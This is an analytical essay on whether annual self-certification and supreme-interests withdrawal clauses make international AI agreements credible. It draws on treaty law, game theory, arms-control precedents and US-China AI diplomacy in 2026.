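# Annual self-certification and withdrawal clauses: how much credibility they give international AI agreements

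## What annual certificates and security exits are, and where AI agreements stand

In an international AI agreement, states make promises to one another about how they, and the companies inside their borders, will build and use artificial intelligence. Each party wants to know whether the others are keeping their promises, and most also want a lawful way to leave if the agreement begins to harm their interests. Two light provisions could meet these needs. Under an annual self-certification, each party signs a yearly statement that it has kept its promises. Under a security exit, a state may leave when it judges that its national security is at stake.

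Governments can easily accept annual self-certification and withdrawal clauses because neither lets foreign inspectors into their laboratories or limits what they can do in a crisis. Critics object that a state has arguably not promised much if nobody checks its compliance and it may leave on its own judgement. Others reply that these terms give rivals who would refuse anything stricter a place to start. A third group holds that statements about AI systems provide little assurance until outsiders can test them. The dispute is about credibility, meaning how much reason the other parties have to believe that a state is keeping its commitment and will continue to keep it.

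### A model agreement

No agreement in force between the leading AI powers is known to pair the two provisions. The design takes its parts from existing treaties and from the practice of AI companies, and a short invented text makes it easier to discuss. Two rival states, A and B, agree as follows:

1. Every January, each state certifies in writing that during the previous calendar year no developer in its territory trained or deployed a frontier model without the agreed safeguards.
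2. Either state may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

There is nothing else in it: no inspectors, no shared register of chips, no penalty.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Because that level keeps changing, drafters tend to use a compute threshold, an amount of calculation used in training above which the rules apply. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper on how such agreements might end, assumes a cap on training compute and points out that models under the cap would still improve as training data and algorithms got better. A certificate about compute could therefore be accurate every year while the capability that prompted the agreement kept rising.

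The phrase "in its territory" also matters because it excludes a developer that rents computers abroad. This is already a problem. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules in November 2026 to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries.

### Certificates, declarations and verification

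A self-certification is a party's signed statement that it has kept its commitment, issued without an outside check. State A might certify, for example, that "in 2027 no developer in State A trained or deployed a frontier model without the agreed safeguards." State A has decided which models were frontier models and whether the safeguards were good enough, and State B receives the conclusion without seeing how State A reached it.

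A declaration is a factual report that a party must submit on such things as sites, stocks, chips or training runs. For example, a state might declare that it has eleven data centres above the size limit and list their addresses. Other parties may or may not be able to check this, but a false declaration is much easier to disprove than a general assurance that everyone used adequate safeguards, because a single fact, such as a satellite photograph of a twelfth data centre, would be enough.

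Verification is how other parties test whether declarations are true and complete. For example, inspectors from State B might visit three of the eleven declared sites and compare the chips there with the list. Truth and completeness need separate tests, because visiting a listed site can check the entry for that site but can't show whether unlisted sites exist. Some draft AI treaties provide for such checks. States also monitor one another through national technical means, which include their own satellites, signals interception and other remote intelligence. The model agreement doesn't stop B from doing this, but it has no procedure for handling a conflict between B's intelligence and A's certificate.

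Hotlines and information exchanges belong to a different category, confidence-building measures. These are voluntary exchanges or contacts meant to reduce misunderstanding, and they do not limit what anyone may build. Most of what the United States and China have agreed on AI so far is of this kind.

### Withdrawal, suspension and exemption

A withdrawal clause is a treaty provision that lets a party leave lawfully, usually after notice. If State A announces that it will cease to be a party on 1 May 2028, the notice period runs from the announcement until that date, and A remains bound by all its obligations throughout. State B, another party, can use that time to prepare. How much this helps B depends on how quickly A could achieve a breakout, which means building up a forbidden capability before the other parties can respond.

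Suspension pauses obligations under a treaty without ending the treaty. For example, State A might declare that it will not apply the safeguards rule from March to September 2028 and will resume it in October. The model agreement has no suspension clause, so A would ordinarily need B's consent.

A security exemption lets a state keep its defence or national-security activity outside the agreement while remaining a party. For example, a clause might read, "The safeguards rule does not apply to models that State A's armed forces develop or use." Unlike a state that withdraws, State A gives no notice, and it can truthfully certify its compliance every year while a military laboratory trains models without the safeguards.

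The model agreement contains no exemption, but a state might try to create one on its own through a reservation, a statement made on joining a treaty that changes the treaty's effect for that state. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that codifies the rules about treaties, limits this in two ways. First, a reservation changes the provisions to the same extent for the other party in its dealings with the reserving state, so if A exempted its army, B's army would be exempt too. Second, if few states negotiated the treaty, and each consented on the understanding that all of it would apply to all of them, a reservation takes effect only if every party accepts it. With only two parties, A would in practice need B's agreement.

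### The supreme-interests clause

The model agreement's withdrawal clause is a supreme-interests clause, the standard form in arms control. Its wording goes back to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up all but underground nuclear tests. The clause, as printed in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, first declares the treaty to be of unlimited duration. It then gives each party the right to withdraw, on three months' notice to the others, "if it decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its country's supreme interests at risk.

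Five years later, the drafters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reused this text and added to it, as Nielsen and Simpson (2004) show by marking the old and new words in the NPT's Article X. A state leaving the NPT must also notify the United Nations Security Council and state the extraordinary events it is citing. The later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty doubles the notice period. FAS's *Article IX*, a commentary on that treaty's exit clause, lists similar clauses in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the START treaty on strategic arms.

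| Treaty | Notice | Who must receive it | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 3 months | the other parties | none in the text |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | the other parties and the Security Council | statement of the events |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 6 months | the other parties, the treaty's Executive Council, its depositary and the Security Council | statement of the events |

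The model agreement follows the bare 1963 form.

On the face of the text, the state that wants to leave decides whether the condition is met. The operative words are "if it decides", and no court or committee has the job of confirming the decision. Joyner (2012), examining whether Iran could lawfully leave the NPT, places it among the treaties whose parties have expressly agreed that each may end its obligations unilaterally. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who helped negotiate the NPT on the American and Soviet sides, insist that the right is qualified: a party may leave only if it has made the decision Article X describes, about the kind of events Article X describes. A paper from the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, supports this reading with the drafting history. It argues that simple notice to the other parties was enough in 1963, and that the words added for the NPT show a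 change of meaning and intent.

Both readings let the withdrawing state make the finding, but they differ on whether anyone else may treat a bad finding as invalid. The added words have some effect here, since a state that must give the Security Council its reasons in writing gives the others something to dispute. The others can do little more than dispute those reasons, though. North Korea invoked the clause in 2003, and the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* criticizes the Council for failing to act on it. Under the 1963 form, A and B would not even have to notify the Council.

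The clause requires that the events relate to the treaty's subject matter and be extraordinary. The second condition looks weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a rival produces startling AI results every few months, while new powers rarely test nuclear weapons. A government that wanted to withdraw from an AI treaty would usually soon have an event it could call extraordinary.

### What applies when a treaty is silent

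Negotiators who cannot agree on an exit clause sometimes leave it out, and then the Vienna Convention's rules on withdrawal apply. (The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law.) Under Article 54, a party may withdraw in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent after consultation. A would leave the model agreement under this article.

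Article 56 covers treaties that have no withdrawal provision. A party may not leave such a treaty unless the parties can be shown to have intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that leaves on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice. Striking out the second clause of the model agreement would therefore leave A and B arguing about what they had intended, rather than clearly bind them to stay. A three-month withdrawal clause makes leaving easier to justify and cuts the minimum notice from twelve months to three.

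Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke, who quotes it in his discussion of AI agreements, finds it hard to foresee what would meet the test but suggests one likely case, in which a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. The conditions are strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. The first condition is hard to meet for AI. Two governments that sign a treaty because the technology is moving fast will struggle to claim later that they did not foresee rapid progress, and a newcomer catching up is among the first risks their advisers would have raised.

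Under Article 44, a state that withdraws must leave the whole treaty unless the text or the parties allow otherwise, so A could not drop the safeguards and keep exchanging certificates. Under Article 45, a state loses the right to rely on Article 62 if, knowing the facts, it agrees that the treaty continues in operation or acquiesces in its continuing. If A learned of an upheaval in October and signed its usual certificate in January, B could argue that A had lost that right. Article 45 does not apply to withdrawal under the treaty's own terms, so A would still have its supreme-interests clause, which gives a cautious state good reason to want the clause in writing.

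### The past year and the years to come

The certificate covers the past year, while the exit clause determines how soon a party can leave. Suppose A signs its certificate for 2027 on 15 January 2028. Even if the certificate is entirely true, it doesn't commit A to staying in the agreement, and A can give notice on 1 February and be free on 1 May. B must decide in January whether to hold back its own developers for another year, so it needs to know both what A did in 2027 and what A will do in 2028.

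Suppose, for illustration, that B thinks it 90 per cent likely that A kept its word in 2027, and 80 per cent likely that, if it did, A will stay in and keep its word through 2028. The chance of both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. Credibility depends on both figures and cannot exceed the lower one. Perfect inspection would raise the first figure to 100 per cent, but the total only to 80. A treaty that nobody could leave might raise the second figure, but it would not ease B's doubts about 2027, and a state that cannot leave lawfully can still cheat.

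### AI agreements at the end of 2026

The closest thing the United States has to a certification scheme for frontier AI is a voluntary, one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the text of its four layers. In the first, a company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from breaking into other systems. In the second, an internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults. In the third, an independent external auditor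 or evaluator assesses the same things. In the fourth, an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the repairs happen.

The accord commits the companies only weakly to its four layers, stating that "we believe each company should implement" them. A former negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investment for security risks writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a government lawyer would immediately strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can ever show that a company has broken a promise worded that way. The accord creates no legal duty and carries no penalty. Business Standard reported that it also names no common auditor or testing method. The closing lines are firmer, and there the companies say they are "committed to doing this" whether or not the law ever requires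 it.

After officials met the companies on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company would form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026, and would have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the January date to review compliance with the accord. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called the accord "nonbinding".

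That January board review somewhat resembles the certificate in the model agreement, but the milestones don't include publishing its findings or repeating it in 2028. The accord is stronger in one respect, since an outside auditor is a step towards verification and A and B have none. But it creates no obligations between governments, and it needs no exit clause because a company can stop following a voluntary text without giving notice.

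The United States and China have put less in writing. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet answered. Days later Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for such incidents, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected it to meet by November. In mid-November VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported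 that the alert mechanism was not yet operational and that senior officials still relied largely on direct contact. Even in full working order, the channel would be a confidence-building measure that let each side learn sooner about the other's accidents without limiting what either could build.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He described the scope inconsistently, referring to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. In the Chinese summary of the meeting, Xi called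 for AI to stay under human control, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the summary mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The same report raises the question of whether a human could satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation, or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Since nobody has written down the commitment, a state could hardly certify that it had kept it.

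Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no detail on their content or timing. The two expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. But Trump had just told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

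The terms Finke proposes come fairly close to the exit half of the model agreement. He imagines the NATO states and China accepting a cap on training compute for a fixed period while a new organization works out the conditions under which development could safely go further. Any member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, one month more than A and B require of each other. He also assumes that no member can halt another's AI development, and acknowledges that members would then keep to the agreement mainly because breaking their word would damage their reputations.

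## The view that such an agreement is hollow

Critics of an agreement like the one between A and B doubt that a fear for reputation could hold it together. Their strongest argument has five steps:

1. A certificate tells B nothing, because a state that cheated can sign it as easily as a state that complied.
2. Certificates are least reliable where cheating pays most.
3. A state that judges for itself when it may leave has promised only to stay while staying suits it.
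4. States therefore sign only what they would have done anyway.
5. The agreement does harm, because other states become less watchful and nobody builds anything stronger.

This view comes mostly from game theory and political scientists' work on treaties. Writers on AI have endorsed only parts of it.

### Whether a free statement can inform

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when it is costless, nonbinding and impossible for the listener to verify (Farrell and Rabin, *Cheap Talk*, 1996). A's certificate comes close to this. Suppose one of A's developers trained a frontier model without the safeguards in 2027. B will probably drop its own restraint if A admits this, but nothing happens to A if it signs the usual certificate. A compliant state would sign too, so the certificate gives B no more reason than before to think that A complied.

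Farrell and Rabin use the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when the employer does not. If Sally would be miserable in a job that didn't suit her, she tells the truth, and the employer can believe her because a bad match hurts them both. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, she claims high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing. The critics assume that A is in the second position.

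The founding model of the subject, in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), also covers the cases in between. A sender knows something, and a receiver acts on the sender's report. When the two want somewhat different things, the sender can still convey something, but only in broad categories ("high" or "low", say) instead of an exact figure. Broad categories help because they rule out small exaggerations. An applicant who would like to seem slightly better than she is may find that the next category up would put her in a job she couldn't handle. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the receiver can learn. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, corrected errors in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

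A statement that is as easy to make falsely as truthfully can still be informative, but not when honest and dishonest speakers want the listener to believe the same thing. The model agreement makes this problem worse by accepting only one answer. A state that fell slightly short must either admit failure or sign the same statement as the worst offender. If the form let A report partial compliance, A might disclose more of the truth, provided B reacted mildly to small lapses.

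Officials may also suffer some loss if they sign a false certificate. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models speakers who lose something by lying, and a country could impose such a loss by prosecuting officials who sign false certificates, though the model agreement doesn't require this. Even statements that carry no such loss can affect what adversaries believe about each other's intentions, according to *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010), which models crisis bargaining where a threatened state can do more than back down or stand firm. That is an exception to the critics' claim, but it concerns intentions, and A's certificate is about what A has already done.

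On AI, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* comes closest to the critics' claim. The board's independent scientists, who advise the Secretary-General but do not speak for the UN, wrote that self-reporting does not replace external oversight and verification. That is a milder claim than saying self-reports are worthless, and they expected a gradual approach to checking computing power to begin with tamper-resistant audit trails, self-reporting or both.

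### When cheating pays

If reports convey less as interests diverge, a certificate is least informative when B most needs it. When one of A's laboratories is close to a breakthrough, B would most like to know whether A has kept its word, but A also has the most reason to hide a violation.

The naval powers between the world wars faced this problem with announced ship sizes. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) recount in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that the Washington Naval Treaty let the United States convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics inhibited its response to those it knew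 about or suspected.

McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that nations cheat when they see their security or prosperity under threat, and that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". They also think AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons were. Governments had a clear goal in the nuclear case and often needed to track only scarce or bulky components, whereas people disagree about what "safe" or "aligned" AI means even within one country. Outsiders would probably need deep access to models, data and code, and McBride and Thierer think it highly unlikely that anyone would grant it.

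Their prediction about access now looks less certain. The magazine Nautilus reported that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for permanent outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to accepting them. But accepting domestic evaluators is a much smaller step than admitting a rival state's inspectors.

McBride and Thierer's main concern, however, is the American lead in AI. They call dialogue wise and binding limits foolish, because rivals would use the limits to catch up. Someone who thinks the agreement between A and B is hollow would usually want it strengthened, but McBride and Thierer would like a stronger version less, because it would bind the United States more tightly.

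A certificate can still work when the parties are tempted to cheat. Downs and colleagues describe governments' efforts to stop oil tankers from polluting the sea. From 1954 to 1978 the rules limited discharges, and ships exceeded the limits many times over. Negotiators then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the International Oil Pollution Prevention certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. A and B have a certificate too, but they have no equivalent of the port authorities to enforce it.

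### Leaving on one's own judgement

A decides for itself whether extraordinary events have jeopardized its interests, and AI will lead to many events that it could cite. The critics conclude that A has promised to keep the safeguards only for as long as it wants to.

Some governments may want an agreement that is easy to leave. In trade, as Downs and colleagues explain, political leaders know that a recession or a foreign competitor's breakthrough may one day make protecting an industry very attractive. Since most of them face the same risk, they agree on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to allow it when the pressure is great. Two governments unsure which of them will lead in AI could choose a loose exit clause for the same reason.

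Inspection would not solve this problem. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2018 US withdrawal from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as evidence that an agreement can depend on whether the key nations follow through. International inspectors reported that Iran initially kept complying after the US left, so the deal lost a party even though its checks were working.

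Removing the withdrawal clause might make matters worse. If McBride and Thierer are right that threatened states cheat, a state with no lawful way out would be more likely to cheat in secret, and B would lose the warning that notice of withdrawal gives. Even if the treaty imposes no penalty for leaving, A has a reason to stay, because withdrawal would free B's developers at the same moment as its own. If both governments prefer mutual restraint to a race, each may stay for years. A would still keep its promise only while doing so was convenient, but B's restraint would be part of what made it convenient. This reply fails if A believes that a short head start would give it a permanent lead.

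### What states would have done anyway

In the 1990s a group of scholars, whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, found that states generally comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them. These scholars attributed most violations to unclear texts, weak administrations or social and economic change, and recommended help and transparency over punishment.

Downs and colleagues answered that a good compliance record may only mean that states chose treaties with easy promises. They illustrated this with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any damage. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have switched to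 easier pieces. She needed a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose "depth of cooperation", the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

They use a model of two states with tariffs of 100 per cent to explain why depth matters. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. The injured state can respond by suspending its cooperation. Doing so for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even ending cooperation permanently cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumed payoffs and can't be applied directly to AI, but deeper AI agreements would also need heavier punishments. The heaviest punishment B can impose under the model agreement is to end it, which B will do only if it finds out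 that A cheated.

The early nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow were shallow in this sense. The first SALT agreement froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at roughly the existing number while allowing more missiles on submarines. SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The White House accord of September 2026 raises a similar worry. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney quoted in Nautilus, objected that it lets AI companies define safety on their own terms. A company that sets its own definition could report full compliance every year without changing anything.

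The critics' claim that states sign only what they would have done anyway goes beyond the evidence. Downs and colleagues write that most treaties ask for modest changes, and they accept that some arms treaties without enforcement provisions appear to require large ones. START cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues suspect that these cuts were easier than they appear, because the Soviet political system was collapsing. START also let each side inspect the other, so it is a poor precedent for relying on self-certification.

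Downs and colleagues say of shallow agreements that "nothing is wrong with this situation in itself", and there is a good reason to agree. Two states may both want restraint and still race because each fears that the other will. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how a few states that would arm whatever anyone else did can set off a race. Nervous states arm for fear of meeting one of them, calmer states arm for fear of the nervous ones, and under some conditions a race becomes certain although almost everyone wanted to avoid it.

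Baliga and Sjöström call an arms treaty without an enforcement authority "pure cheap-talk", yet they find that such talk can reduce the chance of an arms race almost to zero if states determined to arm are rare enough. A promise to do what both sides already preferred would then be shallow but very useful.

The result is less reassuring about a determined cheat. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, the most aggressive states send the same friendly message as the peaceful ones. Moderately tough states reveal themselves because they would rather send a hostile message and know what to expect than send a friendly one and remain unsure. B could therefore be right, on average, to calm down and still be unable to recognise the worst kind of A.

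Talk also doesn't help when each side would do better by racing whatever the other does. Farrell and Rabin give an example in which two partners earn 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker earns 8 and the other earns 5. Each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does, so a promise to work hard is worth nothing. How useful a shallow AI agreement would be depends heavily on which of these situations governments think they are in. Leaders who expect the winner of an AI race to gain a lasting strategic advantage will tend to think they are in the second.

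### False reassurance

The critics' last charge is that a certificate is worse than useless, because people will rely on it. Baliga and Sjöström point to the naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British. British leaders worried that they could not easily assess Hitler's real strength, but thought trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler did not intend to respect the treaties he signed. In 1940 his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, said that the western powers "left us alone and let us slip through the risky zone".

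A weak agreement may also take the place of a stronger one. Downs and colleagues give the example of the Mediterranean Plan, in which governments reached consensus by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping, after which pollution increased. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, sees the White House accord as a similar substitute for regulation. His summary of it, quoted in Nautilus, begins "We agree not to be regulated" and ends "Trust us". The accord does leave open the possibility of regulation, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

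The charge that certificates give false reassurance is hard to reconcile with the claim that they carry no information. If B knows that A's certificate is worthless, B has no reason to relax. Both criticisms can be true only if they apply to different people. Intelligence analysts might ignore the certificate, for example, while a legislature cites it to cut the analysts' budget. That could happen, but the risk comes from B's own politics, and B can reduce it by continuing to watch A with its own satellites and other intelligence. The British example is also uncertain, since nobody can be sure that Britain would have rearmed faster without the accord.

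To show that a weak agreement displaced a stronger one, the critics would need evidence that governments would have accepted the stronger one. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification, shows that governments may reject it. Wasil and colleagues blame the convention's reliance on self-reporting for the failure to detect a large secret Soviet programme, and conclude that any AI agreement will probably need effective verification as a foundation. But when negotiators offered a verification protocol in 2001, the United States rejected it, partly to protect commercial secrets and partly because a violator could still have hidden work at undeclared sites. This second objection, that the safeguard was too weak, helped to leave the convention without inspections.

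## The view that it makes a first agreement possible

If governments refuse inspections, the alternative to a weak agreement may be no agreement. Annual self-certification and an easy exit could then be the only terms that two suspicious rivals would both accept. The arguments for this view come mostly from studies of trade, environmental treaties and the Cold War, and some apply to A and B better than others.

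### Why an exit might bring states in

A government considering an AI treaty can't know how burdensome or useful it will be. It might find after two years that the safeguards slow its laboratories far more than it expected, or that it had overestimated the dangers. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy against such surprises. A state risks less by joining if it can leave when the benefits disappoint, so Helfer expects more states to ratify, other things being equal. They may also accept deeper commitments than they would if they could never leave.

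Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, treated withdrawal terms as an incentive to join. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, explain that a member knows it can leave if others do or if conditions change, and that a long notice period will stop others from leaving abruptly to take advantage of it. Across 86 agreements, Koremenos and Nau found that longer notice tended to go with problems in which the parties were tempted to break their word. AI is plainly such a problem, so their reasoning supports letting A and B withdraw, but not on three months' notice.

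Peacock and colleagues tested the idea on 619 environmental treaties. For 2004 to 2014, they estimated that a state's odds of signing were over ten times higher if a treaty required more than twelve months' notice of withdrawal than if it required exactly twelve. Compared with a twelve-month treaty, the odds were about a sixth as high with shorter notice and a little over half as high with no stated notice period. The finding on long notice is fragile, because very few treaties had it and the effect reversed in data from the previous decade. But nothing in the figures suggests that a quick exit attracts members.

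The same study gives a different reason to use the standard arms-control clause. A state's odds of signing a treaty with a given notice period were about twice as high if it had already signed four such treaties as if it had signed only one. Peacock and colleagues suggest that legal advisers defend their earlier choices and come to like wording they know. The United States and China both belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their lawyers know the three-month clause well. Familiarity would probably help less with an AI treaty, since Peacock and colleagues expect it to matter most when the stakes are low.

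According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, a state that expects to grow stronger will often join an agreement only if it gets a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China expected to close that gap, it might refuse to be bound by terms that reflected the gap, and the United States might find it easier to concede an exit clause than to offer better terms.

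### Whether an exit prevents secret cheating

The other half of the argument is that states with no lawful way out will cheat. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and thinks a member is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. He adds that little pressure would be enough to make a member violate the agreement if the others had no technical means of halting its AI development.

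States have also left organizations that gave them no right to leave. Helfer cites Indonesia, which left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight of its allies, which left the World Health Organization. All of them returned within a few years and went along with the fiction that they had only paused their participation. The lack of an exit clause did not stop them from leaving, though returning may have been easier because nobody had recorded a formal withdrawal.

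These states all left openly, however, and Helfer asks why a government would announce its departure if it could cheat privately with little risk of discovery. One answer is that it may want the terms changed. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to put pressure on them, and rejoined after they had changed their behaviour. If A thought that the safeguards had become outdated, it could give notice to make B renegotiate, which it could not do by cheating quietly. The exit clause therefore gives a state with a grievance an honest alternative, but it does little to stop A from cheating to gain a secret lead, which is what B would fear most.

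An easy exit also has disadvantages for the states that mean to stay. Helfer observes that a strict withdrawal clause discourages states that aren't serious about complying from joining, which implies that a loose one lets them in. Members who fear that a partner will soon leave have less reason to spend money on compliance. B might sign and still keep an unrestricted training programme ready to start in case A gave notice.

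These worries may limit how much the parties initially promise. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, which models countries unsure of their own future politics, finds that the possibility of exit reduces the best initial level of cooperation. This is hard to reconcile with Helfer's suggestion that an exit allows deeper commitments. Supporters of a modest first agreement could accept the result, since they don't expect deep commitments at the start. According to *Information and International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2010), states are often unsure what a commitment will cost to carry out, so they join cautiously and write treaties that largely preserve the status quo.

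### What leaving has to cost

Trade negotiators use a related device, the escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend a concession without breaking or leaving the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) models two governments that have agreed to lower their trade barriers. In any period, an unforeseen shock, such as a fall in prices or a new technology, may increase the pressure on either government to protect an industry. If the governments can only comply or cheat, a severe enough shock eventually ends the agreement. With an escape clause, a government under pressure can suspend its concession, accept a penalty and then resume cooperating.

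The penalty has to be the right size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the agreement is worth 10 to a government, and that protecting its industry is worth 2 in a mild year and 11 in a severe one:

- If the penalty is 1, the government suspends its concession even in mild years, and the agreement achieves little.
- If the penalty is 5, it complies in mild years. In a severe year it pays the 5, protects the industry and returns.
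- If the penalty is 12, it walks out in a severe year, because losing the agreement costs it only 10.

In practice, governments preferred the less burdensome routes. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it harmed or face retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments invoked that clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Governments invoked the anti-dumping rules, which required no compensation, more than two thousand times after 1970.

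An escape clause can also make a first agreement easier to reach. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out that governments bargain harder when they expect an agreement to last, because they will have to live with its terms for longer. Rosendorff and Milner reply that the terms matter less if either side can suspend them later. A and B might accept a rough definition of a frontier model, for instance, if neither expected to be stuck with it.

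A and B, however, have no escape clause. If B refuses A a suspension, A can only leave, and Helfer notes that one party's departure ends a two-party treaty. Rosendorff and Milner found that arms-control treaties often allow withdrawal but not temporary escape. They argue that this is because sudden domestic pressure matters less in arms control, where the public is less organized and the most important interest is often the military, which may help to negotiate the treaty. AI looks more like trade in this respect, because large companies have invested heavily in it and would lobby against any safeguard that held them back. This reasoning suggests that A and B should have a suspension clause that places a burden on whichever party uses it. For example, A might be allowed to suspend the safeguards for six months if it told B which models it trained in that time.

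The consequences of using a self-judged exit are uncertain. A state that follows the withdrawal procedure breaks no rule, so the others can't impose the treaty's own penalties on it. Helfer thinks the state's reputation for keeping the law may suffer little, but a politically prominent withdrawal can do more lasting damage than a single breach. Withdrawal from the first AI treaty between leading powers would certainly be prominent.

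Rosendorff and Milner's penalty works because a government incurs it whenever it uses the escape clause. A and B face no such fixed penalty for leaving. If A left, it would lose B's restraint, but that loss would matter least to a state that believed it was about to pull ahead.

### What a yearly signature could do

A may not know whether it complied, because its promise covers every developer in its territory and a ministry does not automatically see what private companies train. Critics who argue that A's certificate gives B no information assume that A does know. To sign for 2027 with any confidence, an official would have to ask each developer which models it had trained and with what safeguards. If one company had honestly misread the rule and left out its internal models, the January inquiry could reveal this, and A could correct it before the gap grew.

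This use of a certificate fits the managerial school, whose leading members included Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. That school held that most violations come from unclear rules and weak administration. If so, a routine that makes officials look for problems may achieve more than a threat of punishment. Helfer similarly lists inattention, delay and lack of resources among the causes of non-compliance, alongside deliberate policy. The argument holds even if A isn't honest about everything, as long as there are some violations its government would rather fix than hide.

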